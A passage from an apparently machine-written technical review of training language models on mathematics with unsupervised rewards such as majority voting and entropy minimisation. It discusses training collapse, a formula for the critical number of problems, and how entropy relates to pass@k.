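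In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that a model's pretraining matters more than whether it is a Qwen model. In their tests, majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen models specialised for mathematics. But majority voting also improved a Llama 3.2 3B base model after they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked reasoning.

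### Why does longer training backfire?

He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training with majority voting at first worked as well as training with correct answers. Later, the model's answers agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports sharp declines under majority voting in three Qwen models.

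The form of the reward affects how a model fails. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats, and another has 400 tokens with an average of 0.1. The totals are 30 and 40 nats, so a reward for low total entropy favours the short response, and a reward for low average entropy favours the long one. In experiments by He, Zuo and colleagues, rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy led to repetition. RENT, another 2025 method for training on confidence, also rewards low average entropy. Majority voting and self-certainty failed more gradually in He, Zuo and colleagues' experiments, but self-certainty collapsed in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried.

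The number of training problems matters as well. With 600 steps in every run, majority voting was stable on 32 or 128 problems and failed on 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to changes that affect every problem at once, such as a growing preference for one particular number. As problems are added, each one's own answer sharpens more slowly, which gives the shared preference more time to take over. In a model with two possible answers per problem and three votes, the critical number of problems is roughly

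$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\left[F^\star/F(p)\right]},\qquad F(p)=p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here $p$ is the starting probability of the preferred answer, $\delta$ is the size of the initial random push, $\lambda$ is how strongly the problems are linked, and $F^\star\approx0.096$ is the largest value of $F$. With $\delta$ and $\lambda$ fixed, raising $p$ from 0.6 to 0.75 makes the critical number about 27 times as large. When $p$ is above roughly 0.79, the simplified model never collapses.

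In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But the formula's predictions for that network were poor and usually underestimated the risk.

This account also helps reconcile two findings about starting entropy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that models that start with higher entropy gain more at first, while He, Zuo and colleagues found that they collapse sooner. These models have more formatting errors to fix, but their majority answers are also easier to push in a common direction.

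### Does this conflict with keeping entropy up?

Research on lowering entropy and research on preserving it conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different stages of training. Entropy minimisation produces its gains within tens or hundreds of updates. Cui and colleagues, who trained with correct answers, also found that most of the accuracy gain came early, while entropy was falling fastest. Methods for preserving entropy are mainly meant to help after this early improvement.

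Reports that minimising entropy helps mostly use accuracy on one attempt, whereas the benefit of preserving entropy appears mainly in pass@k. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that EMPO improved pass@k for up to about 16 or 32 attempts, but with many more attempts the base model caught up with or overtook the EMPO-trained model. Yue and colleagues found much the same for RLVR.

Variety is also more useful when a checker can recognise a right answer. In the second problem of the worked example, the right answer has a probability of 30%. RLVR would reward it and could eventually make it the most likely answer, whereas majority voting usually penalises it because a wrong answer is more common. Preserving entropy would slow the fall in the right answer's probability but would not steer the model towards that answer.

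Researchers still disagree about whether variety is a good sign in itself. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's responses stayed more varied than Qwen's during training on eight mathematics problems, yet Llama improved less on new problems. Much of its variety came from responses whose reasoning did not support their answers. When they counted only responses with sound reasoning, the models with more variety improved most.
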